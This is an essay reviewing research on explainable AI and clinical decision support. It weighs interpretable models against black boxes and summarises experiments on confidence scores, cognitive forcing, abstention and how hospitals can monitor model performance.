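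Other critics focus on the explanations. Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods give false reassurance about individual cases, and recommended relying on validation instead. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who say that explanations added to an opaque model produce only "ersatz understanding", in which people believe they understand the model better. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* quotes the Harvard researcher Rajpurkar, whose team found that saliency maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". Some clinics already use these maps to check the quality of AI readings of chest X-rays.

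Rudin and Ghassemi and colleagues all distrust explanations added to opaque models, but Rudin would replace the opaque model with a readable one, while Ghassemi and colleagues would keep it and test it more thoroughly. Which approach is better depends on how accurate the readable model is and how much the tests can reveal, so more evidence that heatmaps are unreliable cannot settle the disagreement.

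### Can trust be justified without understanding?

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) make a more philosophical argument. Suppose one algorithm classifies skin cancers and another explains its classifications. The doctor needs a reason to believe the second algorithm, which may be biased or ignore important variables. A third algorithm could explain the second, but the doctor would then need a reason to believe that one too.

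Their alternative is *computational reliabilism*, which holds that a doctor is justified in believing an output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. High accuracy on a test set is not enough to show this. According to Buijsman, the evidence may also include formal checks of the software, the competence of the experts involved and the standards of the research behind it. His example is a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test but would still not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure is not a dependable indicator of crime.

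The argument about explaining the explainer is sound, but it does not apply to the rule list. The rules are the computation, so a judge needs no second algorithm to understand them. The example of the faces also supports Rudin's position more than it seems to. Experts can reject that system because they know what it relies on, which they often don't know about a neural network.

Durán and Jongsma do not claim that reliability settles what a physician should do. A physician may be justified in believing that a dose is the most effective and still have to consider whether the patient wants the treatment. They also acknowledge that a reliable algorithm can make experts' decisions worse, but leave this out of their argument.

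### What a validation study can miss

Validation measures how well a system performed on past patients. The system's accuracy may fall when the patients, equipment or treatment changes, and the same model can need different alert thresholds at different hospitals, as Epic's did. London himself warns in *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022) that structural problems in medicine affect both the data developers use to build models and the settings where hospitals use them.

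A randomised trial would be a much better test of the pneumonia model than past records, but it could still miss the fault. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 patients to ordinary care and 1,000 to care guided by the model, and that 100 patients in each group have asthma. With the same death rates as before, the results would be:

| | Ordinary care | Care guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 patients with asthma | 5 | 20 |
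| Deaths among 900 other patients | 99 | 99 |
| All deaths | 104 | 119 |

A difference between 104 and 119 deaths could easily be due to chance in a trial of this size. The difference between 5 and 20 deaths among patients with asthma is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers would see it only if they compared those patients separately. If the model also saved 15 patients without asthma, the total deaths would be identical. Reading the model would give the researchers a reason to look at asthma, and they would learn from the trial how many people the fault killed.

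The philosopher Maya Krishnan, whom Buijsman discusses, points out that developers can also detect and correct discriminatory bias without understanding the model, by comparing outcomes between groups. This works well when someone has thought of the groups and can identify them in the data.

Grote, a philosopher at the University of Tübingen, argues that opacity matters because it can make it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings, and harder for clinicians to make good decisions with it. He compares added explanations, reliabilism and models designed to be interpretable, and considers the last the most promising.

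### Accurate advice and worse decisions

London assumes that a more accurate model leads to better outcomes. Buijsman accepts that outcomes matter but disputes this assumption, because in high-stakes work a person usually decides what to do with the model's output.

His best evidence is an experiment by Dell'Acqua, in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate made worse assessments than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. They also spent less time on each candidate and clicked on less of the information, apparently because the better system made them less careful.

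Telling users how accurate a system is may not solve this. Buijsman cites an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which people agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when they were told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when they were told it was 60 per cent accurate. A hospital can use validation results to choose between products, but those results may hardly change how its doctors behave.

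Another of his examples is weaker. He says that in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment on hotel reviews, people advised by a system that was 86 per cent accurate did no better than people without it (53.9 against 55.5 per cent) because they stuck to their own answers. But half of the advice in that experiment was wrong, so following it more often would not have helped.

These experiments show that researchers have to test the person and the system together, but not that explanations would help. Buijsman concedes that feature attributions and counterfactual explanations have made little difference to people's decisions. But he argues that they have not improved people's understanding of the systems either, so the experiments are weak evidence about what real understanding would achieve. This is a fair point about many of the studies, but the apartment price experiments are harder to reconcile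 with his argument, because people who saw the simple model's weights did understand it better and still did not catch more of its large errors.

An experiment by Spatola gives some direct evidence on how people respond when a system gets worse after they have learned to trust it. People solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either just the answer or the answer with an explanation. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it when its accuracy fell. The explanations seem to have kept people more alert. This matters for hospitals because a model's accuracy can fall long before anyone repeats the validation.

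Buijsman also thinks explanations improve decisions over time by helping people correct mistakes. A loan applicant can find a false income in her file just by looking at the data. But if she accepts the data and thinks the bank is wrong to treat seasonal work as unstable, she can object only if she knows that the model does this. Engineers have a similar problem. It was easy to guess why Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, but the causes of subtler errors may not be apparent from the errors themselves.

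Other philosophers hold that people are owed reasons even if giving them would not change the outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh, for example, bases a right to explanation on people's ability to speak up for their own interests. This argument does not depend on how accurate the system is, so a validation study cannot rebut it. However, the argument does not establish how much detail people are owed.

### Opaque systems in other roles

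Buijsman's conclusion is milder than Rudin's. He accepts that if people demonstrably make better decisions with an opaque system, no one can object to it on grounds of outcomes. He doubts this will happen often when the system recommends the final decision and a person merely checks it. He would rather give the system a different job, so that the person can explain the decision without referring to the model.

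One of his examples is a tool for suspected sepsis that proposes diagnoses and suggests tests that would reduce the uncertainty. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results she knows how to interpret. Another is a health insurer whose software approves straightforward claims automatically. Employees assess the rest without seeing any advice, so every customer whose claim is rejected can get reasons from the person who rejected it.

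These arrangements avoid only some problems. A doctor can explain a diagnosis from the tests she ordered, but she may never think of a test that the software failed to suggest. The insurer's arrangement works because automatic approval does the customer no harm, and a mistake costs only money. Many medical decisions have no such safe option. If software automatically sent home patients it rated low-risk, its mistakes would affect people no doctor had examined.

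### How much accuracy do readable models cost?

The answer depends heavily on the type of data. Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as age, income and number of previous offences. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more by reading the models, then finding and correcting errors in the data. In 2018, the credit scoring company FICO held a competition and asked entrants for a black box and an explanation of it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well on the data, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

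Rudin explains such results with what she calls the *Rashomon set*, the collection of all models that are almost as accurate as the best one. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists or that a hospital's analysts could find it. Rudin says she has never met a high-stakes problem that required a black box. But she is an expert at building readable models, and she acknowledges that many organisations have no one with those skills.

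Later evidence is broadly consistent with hers but not decisive. Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but they date from 2020 to 2022 and so do not cover the newest methods. Wong and colleagues found that Epic's revised sepsis model outperformed its simpler predecessor, but Epic had changed more than the type of model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the added complexity.

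If a model makes 100,000 decisions a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more wrong decisions. Users might make up for this loss if they worked better with a readable model. Suppose an opaque system is right 90 per cent of the time, and its users accept 95 per cent of its right advice, override 30 per cent of its wrong advice and then decide correctly in 80 per cent of those cases. They will be right 87.9 per cent of the time. To match this with a readable system that is right 88 per cent of the time, users would have to override about 45 per cent of the wrong advice instead of 30, or accept 96.6 per cent of the right advice instead of 95. The second change looks much easier, but a hospital would have to measure whether either one happens.

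Readable models for images are far less established. Rudin describes a neural network that compares parts of a new photograph with typical parts of its training images and adds up the similarities to reach its answer. It might identify a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in those images. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. The comparisons are part of the computation, which is an advantage over a heatmap. But the network also learns what counts as similar, so a radiologist could see that it had matched two patches of lung without knowing whether the match was based on shape, texture or brightness.

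Medical researchers have mostly used models that are not inherently interpretable. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8 per cent of studies included any form of explainability, usually Grad-CAM heatmaps, and that designs interpretable from the start remain largely unexplored. Models in the studies with explanations outlined tumours slightly better, with an average overlap of 0.916 against 0.891 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.498). It is also little evidence about inherently interpretable models, since adding a heatmap afterwards does not change a model's predictions. How much accuracy such models would lose is therefore still unknown for most medical images.

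Whether a readable model can handle text depends on the task. A hospital that wants to sort letters into urgent and routine can use a model that adds up points for certain words, and anyone can read the list of words and points. No comparably readable model can take a doctor's question in her own words and write an answer about her patient. MYCIN's rules were readable but covered only a narrow field. Requiring readable models would therefore rule out language models for such questions, while allowing language models would mean relying on tests and on checking each answer against its sources.

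In some cases, a hospital can split the job between a language model and a simple score. The model could find a patient's age, breathing rate and blood pressure in the notes, and the score could use them to estimate the patient's risk. A nurse cannot see how the model found the breathing rate, but she can check the number against the notes.

Rudin proposes two rules that would make companies compare black boxes with readable models. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model existed. The milder one would let a company sell its black box but require it to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The stricter rule needs someone to decide what counts as readable and as equally accurate, and Rudin admits that it could discourage companies from useful work if lawmakers applied it too broadly. The milder rule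 would at least give buyers a figure they rarely have now. For example, a hospital choosing a sepsis model could see how many more patients in every thousand, if any, the complex version catches than a simple score does.

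## What helps users judge outputs besides explanations?

A hospital that has bought a sepsis model must help its doctors decide when to follow it, whether or not the model is interpretable. Explanations have often failed to help people catch wrong advice, so researchers have also tried giving users other information, presenting the advice differently, and changing the order in which users do their tasks.

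| Approach | What the user gets | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | One figure for all cases | Almost nothing |
| Confidence score | An estimate of how likely this output is to be right | A percentage to interpret |
| Performance on similar cases | How often the system was right about cases like this one | A percentage to interpret |
| Forced reflection | A chance to form her own view first | Time and effort on every case |
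| Evidence without a verdict | Facts for and against each option | The whole decision is hers |
| Abstention | Advice only when the system is fairly sure | She decides the hard cases alone |
| Training on errors | Experience of where the system fails | Time before she starts using it |

### Overall accuracy and confidence scores

A bank might tell its loan officers that a credit score is right 80 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues' framework implies that this figure can help them decide how often to follow the score, but not for which applications to follow it.

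A confidence score changes from case to case. It is *calibrated* if it matches how often outputs with that score are right. Suppose a bank looks up 200 past loan applications for which its system was 90 per cent confident. If the system was right on 180 of them, its confidence is calibrated at that level. If it was right on only 140, it is overconfident, and a loan officer who takes the 90 per cent literally will follow it too often.

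Calibration does not guarantee that a score is useful. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time and gives every output a confidence of 80 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but a loan officer learns no more from its scores than from its overall accuracy. A calibrated score can also be wrong for particular groups. Among 100 applications with a confidence of 80 per cent, the system might be right about 54 of 60 employees and 26 of 40 self-employed people. The score would be correct for the 100 applications overall, but the system's accuracy would be 90 per cent for employees and 65 per cent for the self-employed.

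Confidence scores are least reliable for cases unlike the training data. In Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the researcher Maximin Lange describes language models that made fluent recommendations for patients whose context they had never been trained on. These recommendations had the same confidence score as those for a textbook case.

### Performance on similar past cases

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared these kinds of information in an experiment with 272 people recruited online. For each case, participants saw facts about a Californian, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether the person earned more than $80,000 a year. They practised on ten cases and then judged 40 more, finding out after each one whether they had been right. The AI was wrong about eight of the 40.

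The researchers produced the figures for similar cases by training a second model, a decision tree, to predict the AI's errors. The tree sorted people into groups, and participants saw how often the AI had been right about the relevant group, for example "82.5%".

| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
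| Prediction and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, by about two correct decisions in 40. They were also slightly more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 80 per cent of the time. Behzad and colleagues tested accuracy only against the group without AI, so it is less certain that either figure improved on the prediction alone.

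Confidence scores and similar-case figures helped mostly when the AI was right, when each about doubled the odds that participants followed it, compared with seeing only the prediction. Neither significantly reduced how often participants followed wrong predictions overall, because two opposite effects cancelled out. Participants believed the figures, and the researchers had chosen the eight errors so that the figures were low for four of them and misleadingly high for the other four. When the figures were low, the odds of following the wrong prediction fell by 39 per cent with confidence scores and 45 per cent with similar-case figures. When they were high, the odds rose to 2.8 and 1.9 times those of people who saw only the prediction.

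In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), the same researchers and a colleague from a medical centre apply this experiment to physicians. They emphasise that showing overall accuracy did not improve decisions, while showing performance on similar cases did. They also say the similar-case figures were especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results support the first claim better than the second. When the AI was wrong but confident, the similar-case figures made people more likely to follow its prediction. The effect was perhaps smaller than that of confidence scores, but the difference was not significant. On average, confidence scores also did at least as well as the similar-case figures.

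This task differs greatly from clinical work. The participants were laypeople who spent about 15 minutes guessing incomes and got immediate feedback, which doctors rarely get. A hospital would also have to decide which patients count as similar. If the groups are too broad, the model's accuracy in each will be close to its overall accuracy, and if they are too narrow, the figures will be unreliable. For example, a model that was right about eight of ten similar patients could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 45 to 97 per cent.

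### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but for a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

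Some participants saw the suggestion and reasons immediately. Others had to decide first and could then change their answer, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | AI with reasons | AI with reasons and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
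| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a large gain on those meals must have been offset by a loss on the meals where the AI was right. The averages imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right. Forcing seems to have made people follow the AI less often in general, which would help more with a poor system than with a good one.

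Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. People who trusted and liked a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that chose a design by user satisfaction might well choose badly. On a ward with 60 alerts a day, a 30-second wait for each would also take half an hour of staff time, and the delay could harm some patients.

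The benefit of cognitive forcing also depends on the user. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants generally enjoyed mental effort. Among those who enjoyed it more, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2 to 11 per cent when the AI was wrong. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance.

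Results from other tasks are mixed. In an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, cited in *First Impressions* (2026), explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. But in an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing methods did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations.

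In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool that showed its findings either at the start or after the radiologist had made a provisional decision. Those who decided first found the advice less useful. This is a reason to be cautious about having doctors decide first when they already reject too much good advice, as they did in *Calibrating Reliance*, where they also diagnosed first.

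### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that decision support systems should stop giving recommendations in many cases. He compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both have good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. Miller argues that most systems behave like Bluster, and that explaining a recommendation only encourages people to fixate on it.

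Suppose a doctor thinks a breathless patient has heart failure. A system like Prudence would show her the findings for and against heart failure, and would do the same for pneumonia if she asked. A system like Bluster would output "pneumonia" and highlight the findings that support it, which gives her little help if she disagrees.

Miller's paper proposes this design but reports no experiment on it. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster, but Buçinca and colleagues' results show why such preferences are weak evidence. He limits the proposal to fairly high-stakes decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore, so it would not suit an urgent sepsis alert. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that weighing the evidence takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

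Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using *weight of evidence*. The standard definition of this measure, for a finding *e* and a hypothesis *h*, is:

Weight of evidence = ln [ P(e if h is true) / P(e if h is false) ]

Suppose 60 per cent of patients who later need intensive care breathe fast, compared with 20 per cent of other patients. Fast breathing then has a weight of ln 3, or about +1.1, in favour of intensive care. If 40 per cent of the patients who need it have normal blood pressure, compared with 80 per cent of the others, normal blood pressure has a weight of ln 0.5, or about −0.7. A nurse whose patient has both signs would see one piece of evidence for intensive care and one against.

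In Le and colleagues' experiments, people who saw evidence for and against each option made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than people who saw a recommendation, though they also rejected slightly more good advice. They also did better than people who saw only an explanation. But the weights given to the evidence still come from a model, and if it learned them from unrepresentative patients, the evidence on both sides will mislead the user. If the user simply adds up the weights, the total (+0.4 for this patient) becomes another recommendation.

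### When a recommendation worked better

One experiment gives some reason to doubt that recommendations stop experts from thinking. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood pressure drugs for up to six difficult sepsis patients, described on paper. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Each physician received one form of AI advice and decided one case without any.

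| Advice | Best treatment chosen | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The advice was often poor, but physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. They also did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. None of the three groups differed significantly from physicians deciding alone, so the experiment does not show that the AI helped.

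Physicians given a poor recommendation often chose a treatment close to it, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and these adjusted plans were usually much better. Recording only whether physicians accepted or rejected the advice would not have shown this. Several physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder about the patient. Those shown options to consider sometimes complained about conflicting suggestions, while those shown options to avoid tended to avoid a good treatment when the system wrongly warned against it.

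Neither list gave the physicians evidence for and against each option, so Sivaraman and colleagues did not test Miller's proposal itself. Their result counts against the idea that less prescriptive advice automatically leads to more independent judgement. The result may not apply to less experienced doctors, who might be less able to improve a bad plan. The physicians spent a median of 106 seconds on each case.

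### Showing the evidence next to the verdict

A system can also give a verdict and let users check the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 people recruited online. Each read eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model labelled each claim true or false, and participants could open two documents it had based its verdict on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The model was wrong about half of the claims.

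Participants in Warren and colleagues' study used the verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong. This gap did not depend significantly on whether they saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the model's uncertainty or no explanation. Almost everyone opened some of the documents, and 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies cited in the paper, where people had to follow links to other websites, only 10 to 28 per cent clicked. Placing the evidence on the same screen probably made checking easier.

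The evidence is the most likely reason people could tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but the experiment cannot confirm this because every group had access to the evidence. Explanations may have led people to check less. Of those who saw no explanation, 83 per cent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those who saw one.

In this experiment, the model was by design equally accurate whether its certainty score was high or low, yet people used its verdict 63 per cent of the time when certainty was high and 47 per cent when it was low. Some scores also made no sense as probabilities. For example, the model classified the windmill claim as false "with 31% certainty", and anyone who read this as a 31 per cent chance of being right should have concluded that the claim was probably true.

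Jingyi Sun, who worked on the experiment, includes the same study in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the thesis does not add an independent result.

Fact-checking suits this approach because a document can settle whether a claim is true, but not whether a forecast will come true. The participants were lay readers who had short documents and up to five minutes per claim. They could reject a verdict by choosing to do more research, without having to do it, whereas a doctor who rejects a diagnosis has to find another. Warren and colleagues also selected the evidence, while a language model's own citations may be false or may not support its claims.

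### Systems that abstain

A system could give advice only when its confidence is fairly high and otherwise leave the decision to the user. Suppose it is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, but in only 110 of the 200 where it is least confident. If it withholds advice in those 200, it will be right in 690 of the remaining 800, or 86 per cent.

Abstaining on hard cases makes a system's advice more accurate but does not necessarily improve users' decisions. That depends on how well users handle the hard cases without advice. If a user is right on 60 per cent of 200 hard cases alone but 65 per cent with weak advice, she makes ten fewer correct decisions when the system abstains. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, physicians did no worse with a poor recommendation than with none, so it is not clear that abstention would have helped them. Neither Sivaraman and colleagues nor Behzad and colleagues tested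 a system that abstained.

Abstention based on confidence also lets through the errors that people find hardest to reject. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, a rule that withheld low-confidence predictions would have removed four of the eight errors and kept the four with high confidence. Users might also check the remaining advice less carefully, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did with the more accurate system.

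The screen also has to show when the system has abstained. If a hospital's software cannot assess a patient because his blood pressure is missing, and it shows no alert, the nurse may assume he is well. If it shows a message such as "not assessed: no blood pressure", she will know to measure it. A milder option is to give the advice but express doubt. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which answers beginning with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance.

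### Practising on the system's mistakes

Users might learn to spot a model's errors by seeing typical ones before they start using it. A hospital could show its doctors 30 past cases, including some where the model failed, let them decide each one, and then reveal the outcome. If the model often overestimates risk in patients on dialysis, the doctors could discover this in an hour instead of after months on the ward.

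*Beyond Confidence Scores* suggests that people learn when to rely on a system more through exposure than through explanation, because participants in the 272-person experiment made better decisions without reporting that they understood the AI better. This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. All the groups that worked with the AI received the same feedback and the same practice, which included two AI errors, but only those who also saw a confidence score or similar-case figures did significantly better than people without AI. Exposure alone therefore does not explain the improvement. People who scored higher in practice also did better later, but they may just have been better at guessing incomes.

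There are other reasons to be cautious about training users on a model's errors. Training in AI did not fully protect physicians from a language model's flawed advice, though it did not include practice on that model's errors. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which forcing functions at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching clinicians about bias beforehand. Behzad and colleagues note that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and that the order in which errors appear can affect overreliance. If the model is wrong in half of the training cases but right 90 per cent of the time in practice, doctors could learn to reject far too many of its outputs.

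A hospital could test the training by randomly assigning doctors to practise on either the model's typical errors or ordinary cases. It would then give both groups new cases, some with the same kinds of error and some with different kinds, and count how often they followed the model's right and wrong advice. The hospital would need the different kinds to tell whether the doctors had become better at judging advice or had only learned to recognise the errors they practised on.

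### Errors that show only across many cases

A hospital can train doctors on a model's typical errors only if somebody has found them, which is hard for an individual doctor to do. Sivaraman and colleagues first tested their sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients whose data had not been used to train it. They estimated that following its recommendations would have led to better results overall than the original doctors' decisions. But the advantage was significantly smaller, and may have disappeared, for patients with abnormal values in several organ systems and for those whose possible treatments varied widely. A physician who treated a few such patients a month could not have seen this pattern, because patients sometimes die after good treatment or survive poor treatment.

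Changes over time are just as hard to see. Suppose a hospital gets 600 sepsis alerts a month, of which 25 per cent are normally correct. If a new blood test changes the data and the rate falls to 15 per cent, the number of correct alerts drops from about 150 to 90, far more than chance would usually explain. A nurse who receives ten of those alerts would expect two or three correct ones before the change and one or two after it, so she cannot distinguish the change from an ordinary bad month.

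A single user cannot judge whether confidence scores are calibrated, whether the model does worse for one group of patients, whether its accuracy has fallen or whether the alert threshold suits the hospital. Ko (2026), a physician in Taiwan, argues that hospitals should turn general principles of responsible AI into specific checks. For prediction models, these cover calibration, thresholds, external validation, changes in performance over time and the number of alerts staff receive. For language models, they include tracking versions and being able to trace sources. Ko does not show that hospitals which follow this advice have better outcomes.

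A hospital could first run the model silently, hiding the alerts from staff so that they cannot influence treatment. It would compare the scores with what happened to the patients, overall and by group, and set the alert threshold using its own results. Once staff see the alerts, the comparison becomes harder, because successful treatment can make a correct alert look false in the records. The hospital would then have to review a sample of cases by hand, and repeat the tests whenever the software, equipment or patient population changed.

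A hospital that uses a decision support system should record how users respond to its outputs. If doctors on one ward override 60 per cent of alerts and those on another override 10 per cent, at least one group may be relying on the model inappropriately, although the patients may also differ. Comparing patient outcomes can help the hospital work out which group it is. The hospital should also record why users override alerts. If a nurse overrides a false alert caused by a loose sensor, and the hospital finds 15 more like it from the same type of monitor, it can fix the monitors.
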